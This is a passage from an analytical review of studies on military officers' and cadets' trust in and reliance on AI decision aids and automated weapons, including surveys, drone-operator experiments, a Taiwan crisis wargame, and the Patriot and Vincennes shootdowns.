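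Another reason, Lushenko suggests, may be that officers expect AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which senior leaders consider essential to defeating a strong adversary. Officers may also feel obliged to go along with those leaders' plans. In the podcast with his colleagues, Lushenko said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". The experiment did not measure whether officers felt this obligation.

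This account depends on what trust means. In the 2023 article, Lushenko defined it as a belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals, so a person could support a technology without trusting it. In 2026, he defined trust as the decision to use a technology because of such a belief. That leaves much less room for support without trust, since an officer who decides to use a system presumably supports its use.

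Kreps and colleagues introduced the idea of a "trust paradox" in AI, which is people's willingness to support or use AI they do not trust. They surveyed 1,008 American adults in October 2022. Respondents rated how much they supported and trusted randomly varied systems, including self-driving cars, armed drones and AI used in surgery, police surveillance and social-media moderation. The systems also varied in autonomy, precision and who regulated them.

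Support was higher than trust for every feature. The difference was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale.

| Feature of the system | Support minus trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Police surveillance | 0.059 |
| Armed drones | 0.054 |
| Self-driving cars | 0.050 |
| General surgery | 0.047 |
| Social-media moderation | 0.045 |
| Human control, no autonomy | 0.052 |
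| Control shared between human and machine | 0.051 |
| Full autonomy | 0.049 |

All these differences were statistically significant but small. For the reference system, a car under human control with 85% precision, the average ratings were about 3.3 for support and 3.1 for trust, both slightly above the midpoint, so the differences don't mean that the typical respondent supported AI while distrusting it. Kreps and colleagues compare averages rather than the share of people who gave the same system a 4 or 5 for support and a 1 or 2 for trust, which would be the clearest evidence of a paradox.

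### Two attitudes or two questions

A simpler explanation is that people give slightly lower ratings when the question contains the word "trust", whatever they are rating. "Trust" may sound like a stronger commitment than "support". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises that the word can mean several things. One officer may be rating a system's accuracy, while another may be rating whether anyone would be held responsible for its mistakes.

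In the public survey, the gap hardly changed across systems. Full autonomy lowered both ratings almost equally, and maximum precision raised both almost equally. If distrust of AI caused the gap, it should be wider for systems that give people more reason for distrust, but it was slightly wider for systems under human control with no machine assistance than for fully autonomous ones. This favours the simpler explanation, because distrust of a machine's decisions can hardly explain a gap for systems in which humans make all the decisions.

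Kreps and colleagues proposed five reasons for the paradox:

- fear of missing out on something others are using;
- a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks;
- the lack of an equally efficient alternative;
- confidence that later versions will be safer;
- openness about how the technology works.

They tested these reasons in a second experiment, focusing on respondents who read about AI replacing human judgment in social-media moderation. The first four reasons helped explain support, but they explained trust almost equally well, so they cannot account for the difference between the two. Lushenko found a similar pattern among officers. Those who thought other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to adopt it also tended to trust it more.

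*Beyond the machine*, a study of public trust in AI, treats the paradox as a tension between weighing risks against benefits and having underlying reservations. That sensibly describes how someone might feel about AI, but the survey provides little evidence that this tension caused the gap.

The officers' results fit the simpler explanation less well. For strategic decisions under machine oversight, trust and support fell by nearly the same percentage. For tactical decisions under machine oversight, support was significantly higher than trust, and Lushenko says the paradox mostly concerns this scenario. The questions were worded the same way in every scenario, so the wording should not produce a gap in one but not another.

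But a significant gap in one scenario does not show that the scenario caused it. The baseline group may also have given higher ratings for support than for trust. The relevant quantity is how much the gap grew:

change in the gap = (support − trust, tactical use under machine oversight) − (support − trust, baseline)

Lushenko reports a significant difference between support and trust in the first bracket, but no test of the change. Chance may also explain which of the four scenarios has the largest gap.

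Researchers could settle this inexpensively by asking officers the same two questions about a crewed aircraft and a new artillery shell. If support exceeded trust by about as much for those as for AI, the gap would reflect the questions rather than officers' views of AI. Randomizing the order of the questions would also show whether the first answer affected the second.

The difference between the two explanations matters because Lushenko builds on the paradox. He asks whether officers might support handing some control of nuclear weapons to tactical AI they do not trust. He acknowledges that this may sound outlandish and needs far more testing. The experiment varied only the level of decision and the type of oversight, and a general willingness to let machines direct tactical operations is weak evidence that officers would give them any control of nuclear weapons.

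### Cadets and senior officers

The reserve officer cadets who took the conjoint survey in November 2023 rated their trust in the systems described, but not their support for them or reliance on them. Lushenko found that the cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more tolerant of less accurate systems that helped the mission.

Lushenko based the levels of precision on those in the public survey, in which moderate precision meant being right 85% of the time and maximum precision 99%. If the cadets had the same figures in mind, moderate precision would mean 15 errors in 100 identifications, compared with 1 at maximum precision. The senior officer who wanted strike systems to be over 95% accurate would have accepted only maximum precision.

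The cadets' greater willingness to accept an inaccurate system could mean that they trust AI more at every level of precision or that they care less about accuracy. The senior officers' average rating was 0.59 for moderate precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Hypothetical cadet averages of 0.69 and 0.80 would indicate more trust but the same sensitivity to accuracy, while averages of 0.69 and 0.70 would indicate that cadets barely care about accuracy. The second pattern would be much more worrying in a future officer, but Lushenko's 2024 account does not include the averages needed to tell which is right.

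The cadet sample was about five times as large, so its margins of error would be less than half as wide. A feature could therefore have the same effect in both groups but be statistically significant only among the cadets.

Lushenko says that misplaced optimism does not explain the cadets' greater trust. His evidence seems to be that they accepted inaccuracy in exchange for success, which suggests a deliberate trade-off. But a cadet who has never dealt with the consequences of a misidentified target may underestimate the harm those errors cause, which would still be a kind of optimism.

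In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (*Armed Forces & Society*), Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) question the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. They distinguish between tactical and strategic decisions and between human and machine oversight. According to Lushenko's summary in the podcast, cadets could be trained to trust and support machines that direct soldiers, about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. This implies that they currently trust such machines less. Lushenko (2026) also cites the cadet study as evidence that service members don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

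The two sets of cadet results are compatible, because cadets can trust AI more than their future commanders do and still be wary of taking orders from it. The claim about training needs different evidence, because comparing reactions to different scenarios cannot show how a course would change those reactions. Teaching cadets to trust such machines would also be useful only if the machines were trustworthy.

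In the public survey, raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 among senior officers. Moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust by about 0.04 among the public and by 0.09 among the officers. Senior officers therefore seem about as sensitive to accuracy as the public, but more concerned about losing human control. Some of that difference may arise because the officers rated only military technology, while the public rated mostly civilian technology.

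### Age, rank, experience and education

A common explanation for the gap between cadets and senior officers is age, since people who grew up with digital technology may be more comfortable with AI. The public survey gives this some support. Trust was 0.008 points lower on the five-point scale for each additional year of age. If the same relationship held in the military, a 20-year-old cadet would rate AI about 0.2 points higher than a 45-year-old officer.

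Even that figure combines two effects. People may become more cautious as they get older, or people born earlier may have been more cautious all along. Only in the first case will today's cadets resemble today's colonels in 25 years. Being familiar with a technology also doesn't mean understanding it. Sparrow warned in the podcast that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it than they should be, so armed forces should not simply defer to younger people's attitudes.

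Rank could matter separately from age. A senior officer is responsible for how subordinates use a system and may lose a command if the system kills the wrong people, a responsibility cadets do not yet have. But senior officers also hear more directly from leaders who favour AI, which could raise their support without raising their trust. Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks within the war-college sample, but those officers were mostly of similar seniority, so the result cannot show how a colonel differs from a cadet.

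Experience is another explanation. Many of the war-college officers had deployed to combat, made decisions about drones, and trained for years in targeting. They had more chances to see equipment fail and to learn what a mistaken strike does. This might make them demand more accuracy, although officers who had seen a system work well might demand less.

Officers with more education trusted AI less in the four-scenario experiment, but people with more education trusted it more in the public survey. Lushenko suggests that greater or more specialised knowledge makes officers question AI's merits. Both results are correlations. Nearly all officers have a university degree, so additional education among them may partly reflect age, seniority or type of career.

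The cadet comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the two groups differ in all four respects at once:

difference in trust = effect of age + effect of rank + effect of experience + effect of education

The surveys measure the total on the left but can't determine the four numbers on the right. If cadets rated AI 0.3 points higher, age could account for all of the difference, or age could account for 0.1 and experience for 0.2, or rank could add 0.5 while experience subtracted 0.2. A larger sample of the same two groups would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't help divide it. Statistical controls wouldn't help much either, because there are hardly any 45-year-old cadets or 20-year-old colonels to compare.

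Surveying other groups could help separate the effects of rank, age, experience and education. Senior sergeants are often as old as war-college students and have as much experience, but they hold a different rank and usually have less formal education. Some cadets served as enlisted soldiers first, and a few have been in combat. Comparing these cadets with classmates of the same age would give a better estimate of the effect of experience. Researchers would need to survey the same cadets again as they rose through the ranks, and survey new cadets each year, to separate the effects of age and birth year.

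Even if rank clearly affected trust, that would not show who follows bad advice. West Point cadets, who are close in age to the reserve officer cadets, relied less on an adviser described as still in testing. Senior officers have not taken the aircraft task, so there is no comparable measure of their reliance.

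## Studies closer to operations: air controllers, crisis games and fielded systems

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American service members who helped to direct air strikes, asking whether they preferred support from a crewed aircraft or a drone. Both kinds of aircraft were already used in combat, whereas the war-college officers had rated hypothetical systems.

Their survey measured stated preferences and did not cover AI advice. A human pilot flew each drone remotely and talked to the troops by radio. Several later experiments put cadets, officers and security experts into simulated operations with AI and recorded their decisions.

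### Air controllers and remotely piloted aircraft

According to *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018), the sample combined joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft attacking near friendly troops, with joint fires observers, who supply them with targeting information. Respondents came from all the services. The fieldwork ran from 2014 to early 2015 and used snowball sampling, in which respondents lead researchers to further respondents. *Security Studies* published the full study in 2019 as *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*.

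Respondents gave their preference in a range of hypothetical scenarios. When a mission carried a high risk for both the aircrew and the ground troops, 63% preferred a crewed aircraft (quoted in Askonas and Howard, 2018, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*). The preference was strongest, at almost 90%, when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high (quoted in Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*).

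A gap of about 27 percentage points in a sample of 450 is far too large to be due to chance. But the two scenarios differ in more than the danger to friendly troops, so the gap does not isolate the effect of that danger on preferences.

Macdonald and Schneider think that controllers wanted a pilot who shared the risk. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10, an attack jet built to support ground troops, than ten remotely piloted A-10s. However, nobody had ever worked with a remotely piloted A-10, so respondents were comparing something they knew with something they had to imagine. Askonas and Howard object instead that the question played on affection for the aircraft, but this objection is weak because both options were A-10s.

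Macdonald and Schneider call the belief that a drone can complete a mission "confidence", which is close to trust in the ordinary sense. They use "trust" for the willingness to use a drone, which is close to an intention to rely. Their survey measured neither very directly, since a controller can prefer a fighter jet and still be willing to use a drone.

### What the drone pilots said

Anderson and his eight co-authors argued that the survey's results did not match what controllers did in combat. The group included senior pilots of the Predator and the Reaper, the main armed American drones, who had a stake in the answer but also knew the work.

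In the battle for the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk of injury. Some landed within 25 metres. In Manbij, in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and made about 40% of the coalition's air strikes. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the Hellfire's small warhead. The smallest guided bomb that a fighter usually carries could also kill the friendly troops. They say controllers pick whichever aircraft suits the target, and whether it has a pilot on board hardly matters.

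The combat record is good evidence that controllers were willing to use drones at close quarters, but weaker evidence about what they preferred, because a controller who would rather have a fighter will still use a Reaper if nothing else is overhead. Anderson and colleagues answer that if controllers were settling for drones, drones' share of strikes should have fallen as more fighters joined the campaign, but it rose from about 7% in 2015 to 9% in 2016. That counts against a strong aversion to drones, but the change is small, and the totals don't show which aircraft were available for each strike. Most of the campaign also came after the survey had closed, so controllers may have changed their minds by then.

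Some of their criticisms of the sample are harder to answer. Joint fires observers do not have the authority to control an air strike, so part of the sample was giving opinions about a choice it would not make. Roughly half of Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, although Macdonald and Schneider had chosen controllers partly because their careers did not depend on either crewed or uncrewed aircraft. Every armed American drone then in service was a version of one design, which is a narrow basis for predictions about uncrewed aircraft in general.

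Askonas, a political scientist, and Howard, a former controller, attributed the preference to inexperience. Outside special operations units, few controllers had worked with armed drones before about 2010, and the Marine Corps had none of its own. Askonas and Howard expected the preference to fade as controllers used drones more. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from the Washington think tank CNAS, made the same prediction.

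The average respondent in Macdonald and Schneider's survey had directed a drone on only 20% of the occasions when they directed an aircraft. Those for whom this share was above average were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.308). Having controlled an armed drone in combat made no significant difference either. Controllers had met the crew face to face before 12% of missions with crewed aircraft and 6% of missions with drones. The share preferring drones was twice as high among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

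The data fit a modest effect of experience about as well as no effect, so these results don't show that experience is irrelevant. When a doubling is not statistically significant, the group is usually small. Special operations controllers had the most experience with drones, but for security reasons the survey did not identify them.

If controllers wanted someone who shared their danger, they should trust an AI decision aid even less than a distant human pilot, because software has nothing at stake. If they were unfamiliar with the equipment, officers' doubts about an aid should shrink as they use it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and controllers' views of a distant human pilot may not predict how officers would view an AI aid.

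### Drone operators with an advisory system

Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and the universities of Lille and Ghent have run experiments in which military participants receive advice from software. Participants play a drone operator who must decide whether to attack. The researchers record the decisions and ask participants how responsible they feel for them.

The pilot study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), tested 31 Belgian cadets. A simulated radar screen showed groups of friendly troops and, in two thirds of the trials, one enemy. The enemy would kill five friendly soldiers if the cadet did not attack. An attack would remove the enemy but might kill 10, 20 or 30 soldiers nearby. The probability of killing them ranged from 10% to 50% and was lower the farther they were from the target.

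Each cadet worked with three levels of support. At the lowest level, the screen only marked the area where soldiers were at risk. At the middle level, it added a gauge of the expected losses. At the highest level, the system recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected losses. Only the highest level meets the definition of an AI decision aid, and its recommendations came from a simple calculation.

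Multiplying the number of soldiers at risk by the probability gives the expected deaths from an attack:

| Soldiers near the enemy | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Holding fire always costs five lives. Attacking is therefore better in seven of the 15 cases and worse in seven, with one tie.

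Salatino and colleagues found that the level of support made no significant difference to how often cadets attacked. Across all levels, the cadets attacked in 54% of these difficult trials. A cadet who followed every recommendation would have attacked in seven or eight of the 15, or about 50%, so the attack rate would have barely changed even if the cadets had gone from ignoring the aid to obeying it completely. The attack rate therefore cannot measure reliance.

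The share of choices with the lowest expected losses is a better measure. Over all trials, including easy ones with no enemy or nobody at risk, it was 94.1% with basic support, 92.6% with the gauge and 95.8% with a recommendation. Salatino and colleagues conclude that the system's input changed the cadets' moral choices. The share was significantly higher with the recommendation than with the gauge, but not significantly higher than with basic support (p = 0.089). If the whole gain over basic support came from the difficult trials, it would be less than one extra decision in 15.

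The recommendations were also always correct by the experiment's arithmetic, so a cadet could not commit automation bias by following them, even without thinking.

### Time pressure and an aggressive adviser

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave a similar task to 36 cadets and officers. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. The difficult trials now involved civilians and infrastructure as well as friendly troops. The researchers expected participants to rely on the AI more when they had less time.

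They did not find this. Participants attacked in 60% of the difficult trials, 96% of those in which an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those in which it was clearly wrong, and the researchers report no other effect on attacks. The published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included only about 28 of the 36 participants.

Even so, Salatino and colleagues link time pressure to over-reliance in their discussion. Their evidence is that people felt less responsible when they had four seconds, which does not show that they accepted more wrong advice. They cite a civilian experiment that did test this, by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

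A third experiment by the same group addressed the problem of the attack rate. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had cadets play the drone operator without AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. If people follow the advice, the aggressive AI should raise the attack rate and the conservative one should lower it, whereas balanced advice leaves it near the middle. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials.

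This is the group's best evidence that military participants act on a machine's advice. It does not show that they rely on the advice too much, because neither adviser is plainly right in a real moral dilemma, so changing one's mind is not necessarily an error.

All three experiments found that people felt less responsible with AI support. Two of them used a scale from −100, "not at all responsible", to 100, "fully responsible":

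| Participants | Support | Average responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 31 cadets | Basic display | 84 |
| | Gauge of expected losses | 72 |
| | Recommendation | 59 |
| 36 cadets and officers | No AI | 75 |
| | AI recommendation | 69 |

The drop was much larger in the pilot, where cadets gave one rating at the end of each block of trials, so they were judging the system's role as a whole. The later participants rated each decision separately, just after seeing its outcome. In both groups the average rating stayed well above zero, so people still felt mainly responsible.

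The researchers also measured participants' sense of control indirectly. People tend to perceive the gap between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is, and psychologists treat a stronger illusion as a sign that a person feels more in control. In the pilot, the illusion was weaker in the morally difficult trials, and the level of support did not affect it. In the experiment with aggressive and conservative advisers, the illusion was stronger in the difficult trials. These opposite results suggest that the measure is not yet reliable enough to support many conclusions about AI advice.

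Officers who feel less responsible also don't necessarily check less. An officer might study a recommendation carefully, agree with it and reasonably give the system some of the credit. The concern would be more serious if the people whose responsibility ratings fell most also accepted the most bad advice, but none of the three experiments tested this.

### A robot with an opinion

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a longer study, in which 62 American cadets on a military studies course worked through command exercises for three months with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The cadets were assigned at random, 41 to a talking robot with a human-like face and 21 to a person.

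The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They first chose without advice. They chose again after their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant letting more civilians die. They chose a third time after the assistant recommended protecting civilians, which meant letting more soldiers die.

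After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot (48.8%) and 10 of the 21 advised by the human (47.6%) changed their answer. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again after receiving the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer.

Like the aircraft task, the experiment measured how often participants changed their answers after advice, but the rates are not comparable. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes can't be judged right or wrong as they can when an aircraft is either friendly or hostile. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice. Random wavering is unlikely to explain the changes, because nearly all of them went in the direction of the advice. But the prompt also drew attention to total deaths, and might have had the same effect if it had not been attributed to an assistant.

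The nearly identical percentages are weak evidence that robots and humans were equally persuasive. With groups of 41 and 21, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points in either direction, so the robot could have been considerably more or less persuasive than the human.

The cadets' written explanations show a familiar gap between attitudes and behaviour. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others called the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with a human assistant did not question whether their adviser was capable of moral reasoning. Yet the two groups changed their answers at about the same rate, whereas a questionnaire on moral trust would probably have predicted a difference.

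### A crisis game with 214 experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) studied people with more relevant experience. They recruited 214 national security experts from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, government and universities, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026.

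In the game, Chinese militia boats were harassing an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, whose crews could not keep up with the number of threats. The Navy had a new AI system that could tell friend from foe, choose targets and fire the ships' defensive weapons. Teams could recommend letting the AI choose targets and fire, letting it choose targets while a person decided whether to fire, or leaving both decisions to people. They could also order the ships to hold fire.

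The AI was therefore a weapon system, not an adviser to the players. The game measured whether leaders would authorise others to rely on it, a decision made before any operator sees a recommendation. The middle option resembles an AI decision aid, since a sailor would accept or reject each target.

The researchers randomly varied two facts about the system. In tests, it had assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time. Its crew had either basic training, with hands-on practice for only some of them, or thorough training in realistic conditions. At those accuracy rates, the less accurate version might misjudge 30 to 60 of 200 harmless boats, and the more accurate one 2 to 10.

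Neither accuracy nor training had a significant effect on what the teams recommended. In the second half of the game, the system killed Chinese fishermen, and the teams had to plan a response. The researchers varied whether China was trying to seize control around Taiwan or calm the situation, and this did change the experts' choices.

It would be surprising if experts really didn't care whether a weapon was wrong one time in four or one time in forty. The war-college officers clearly cared about precision. The number of teams offers a simpler explanation, because teams and not individuals made the recommendations. With about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, and an option that half of them choose, the smallest difference that would reach significance is roughly:

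1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 24) = 0.28

If higher accuracy had raised the share of teams that let the AI choose targets from 40% to 60%, the game would probably not have detected the difference. The result rules out a very large effect of accuracy, but a smaller effect that would matter to a navy remains possible.

The president's instructions may also have mattered more than the test results. The president told every team to put protecting American lives first, limiting damage to the ships second and avoiding escalation third. The teams also learned that full autonomy would make the defences 25–30% more effective. A team that followed the order of priorities strictly therefore had a reason to use even a mediocre system.

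The second half did not show how a failure affects willingness to use AI. The teams were not asked again how the ships should use the system, and there was no comparison group because every team heard about the same failure.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models play the game in place of the experts. Each model simulated whole teams, including their discussions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI choose targets while a person controlled the firing. Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to their choices.

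Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones might do better. But a simulation that gives the same answer for pacifists and sociopaths is unlikely to capture how a lieutenant's answers differ from a colonel's. This is a reason to be wary of using simulated respondents to make up for the shortage of military ones.

Neither this game nor the cadet experiments gave participants a language model's recommendation to accept or reject. Such advice comes with reasons, and an officer can question it. The reasons might persuade the officer to accept bad advice, or they might reveal a flaw that the officer would miss if given only the answer.

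### Patriot in 2003

Laboratory tasks leave out drills, orders and fear. Accident inquiries describe all three, although they cover only cases that ended badly.

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed its two crew. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's. The battery's crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to act. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

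The British board of inquiry, reporting in 2004, traced much of the error to decisions made before that minute. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. Patriot crews had trained to react quickly and to trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so it had a poorer picture of the air traffic around it. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

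Respondents in the aircraft task decide for themselves how much weight to give the advice, whereas the Patriot crew's training and the system's settings had already largely determined this. Kahn argues that having a human operator does not by itself make a machine safe. The Tornado inquiry supports this, since the crew's training pushed them towards accepting the classification.

The crew's incentives also differed from a cadet's. Suppose that waiting would cost 10 lives if the missile were real, and firing would cost 2 if the aircraft were friendly. With p as the probability that the warning is right, firing has the lower expected cost when:

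2 × (1 − p) < 10 × p, or p > 17%

In the earlier example of a system that raises 41 false alarms and 9 true ones, 18% of the warnings are right. On these invented figures, a crew that fired at every warning would hit friendly aircraft about four times out of five and still lose slightly fewer lives than a crew that always waited. Whether a crew relies too much on the system therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does and whether the crew had time to check, so it can't be judged just by counting the wrong warnings the crew accepts.

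### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion under extreme stress, because the crew overrode a correct reading from the ship's Aegis system.

The US Navy's investigation supports a slightly different description. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. There is little sign that anyone considered the data and decided not to believe them. The crew seem to have misread or misreported the data because they expected an attack, which is not really the same as rejecting the system's advice.

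An advice task would miss this kind of error because it shows the recommendation alone on the screen in plain words. On the Vincennes, the relevant numbers appeared among many others, and the captain heard them from subordinates. Once someone had announced that the aircraft was a fighter, later reports tended to fit that belief. Training the crew to trust the computer more would not have helped much if they thought they were already reporting what it showed.

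The captain was also under pressure to act. His ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and he had only a few minutes to decide about the aircraft. The year before, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired in its own defence. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, but a captain who remembered the Stark may have expected more blame for holding fire than for shooting.

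### Why accidents cannot give a rate

It is tempting to treat the two Patriot shootdowns as a measure of over-reliance. Two of the eleven Patriot launches in the Breaking Defense count hit allied aircraft, or 18%. But that is the share of launches that went wrong. The rate of over-reliance would have to start from a different total:

wrong warnings that crews followed / all wrong warnings that crews received

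Crews followed 100% of wrong warnings if they received only two, but about 5% if they received 41, as in the hypothetical example. The two accidents are consistent with either rate because inquiries rarely examine cases in which a crew correctly ignored a false alarm.

Comparisons between systems have the same problem. Askonas and Howard count one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens for crewed aircraft, but acknowledge that there were many more crewed aircraft. Without the number of strikes each type made near friendly troops, the counts don't show which was safer. Similarly, one famous accident caused by trusting a machine too much and one caused by trusting it too little don't show which mistake crews make more often.

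Exercises could supply the missing totals, because the organisers know which aircraft are friendly and the software can log every warning and the crew's response. A navy that kept those logs could count the false alarms its crews ignored as well as the ones they followed.

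## Opinion surveys of officers in different countries

Researchers in Finland, Australia and Britain have surveyed officers and cadets about new military technology, mostly by asking everyone the same questions. These surveys measure stated attitudes, not how much respondents rely on the technology in practice. The Finnish survey comes closest to the choice an officer faces with an AI decision aid. Others concern armed robots or changes to the human body, so their results are much less informative about AI advice.

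Questionnaires like these, with no random variation, can show how common a view is among respondents but not what caused it. Suppose 60% of officers who have used an AI tool trust it, compared with 40% of those who haven't. Using the tool may have built their trust. But officers who already trusted AI may have been keener to use it, or officers in technical branches may be both more trusting and more likely to have the tool. To find out whether using the tool builds trust, an army would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of its officers and compare trust in the two halves.

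Asking officers for their reasons does not solve the problem, because an officer who says that more testing would increase their trust is making a prediction that may be wrong. In the nine-country experiment, describing an algorithm as thoroughly tested raised switching only slightly.

### Finnish staff officers

Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The students came from every branch of the armed forces and from the Border Guard, and officers at their level have usually served for ten to fifteen years. Of the roughly 194 students invited, 134 answered, a response rate of 69%, compared with 45% at West Point.

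The students rated six statements, three about AI and three about cyber warfare, from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). About two thirds also explained their answers in writing. In every statement, the practice described was legal and other NATO members had approved something similar. This removes two obvious objections, so the answers may overstate support for adopting these practices now.

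Turunen and Keinonen's main finding is that officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that people stayed involved in the decisions. The officers' written answers show that this condition was important to them.

According to the first statement, AI "could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations", including by giving orders to soldiers. Many respondents objected that a machine should not make decisions for people, above all about lethal force, because a human must bear the responsibility. Others thought AI's speed and rationality would make it useful for giving orders. A few said that AI might as well give the order when there is practically no alternative, or that it could command autonomous systems but not people.

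Ratings of this statement are hard to interpret. "Could" may mean that AI is able to run an operation or that it should be allowed to, and respondents' comments address both meanings. An officer might also accept software that manages an operation but not software that gives soldiers orders, and the scale allowed only one answer. Several respondents found it hard to say what counts as a strictly limited operation.

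The statement closest to describing an AI decision aid was "I could directly rely on the common operational picture" generated by an AI system. A common operational picture is a shared display of where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing. It does not recommend an action, but an officer still has to decide whether to act on it. The statement measures expected reliance, which is closer to behaviour than a trust rating but is still self-reported.

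Many officers said they could rely on such a picture only if the system had been tested sufficiently, had proved reliable in practice, and worked in a way its users could understand. Some thought AI could combine far more data than a person and make fewer mistakes, but still wanted a person to interpret the result. Others did not yet trust AI with this task but expected to later.

The first two conditions describe calibrated trust, since they tie reliance to evidence of performance. The third is different because a system can be accurate without being easy to understand, and the reverse. Some respondents were more relaxed about uncertainty in cyber operations. They thought ordinary risk assessment was enough, since nobody fully knows the consequences of artillery or nuclear weapons in advance either. If the same officers wanted to understand how an AI system worked before relying on it, they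 were holding it to a stricter standard.

Turunen and Keinonen also suggest that officers trust a system more as they understand how it works, and that the American and Australian surveys had the same result. The Finnish comments show only that officers expect their own trust to grow this way. In Lushenko's four-scenario experiment, officers with more education trusted AI less, although general education is not the same as understanding a particular system.

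The conclusions are also unclear about how closely people should be involved. Turunen and Keinonen say the officers want a human "on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises the system and can step in. Many of the comments instead describe a human "in the loop", who makes the final decision. An AI decision aid puts a person in the loop, because nothing happens until someone accepts the recommendation. A system with a person on the loop may act unless someone stops it, which gives the system much more control.

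### The shift by autumn 2025

Responses to the Finnish surveys changed most clearly on the statement that AI use "should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring tasks". In the earlier survey, opponents of a limit argued that it would deliberately weaken Finland's forces, and that commanders should decide case by case, according to reliability, security and usability. Supporters cited the immaturity of AI and humans' ability to think originally. By autumn 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible. Respondents argued that limits would only give an advantage to adversaries, who would develop military AI anyway.

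That argument is about competition, not accuracy, so an officer could think that AI often makes mistakes and still oppose a limit that Russia would ignore. Turunen and Keinonen report no similar shift in views on relying directly on an AI-made operational picture, so the officers may have come to support wider use without trusting AI more. Lushenko's war-college officers also supported some uses of AI more than they trusted it.

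The change may not mean that any individual officer changed their mind, because each course has different students. Turunen and Keinonen call it significant but report no statistical test. If each year supplied about half of the 134 respondents, chance could produce a difference of up to about 17 percentage points. The statement may also have meant something different to the 2025 respondents, who probably had more experience of language models than those in 2023 and so might have found it stranger to limit "artificial intelligence" to routine monitoring.

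Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the 2023 students to respond to the same statements again. If their answers had also moved towards wider use, differences between the courses could not be the whole explanation.

### Australian cadets and armed robots

For *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed more than 800 cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24, and 27% were women. Of the respondents, 45% were from the Army, 33% from the Air Force and 22% from the Navy.

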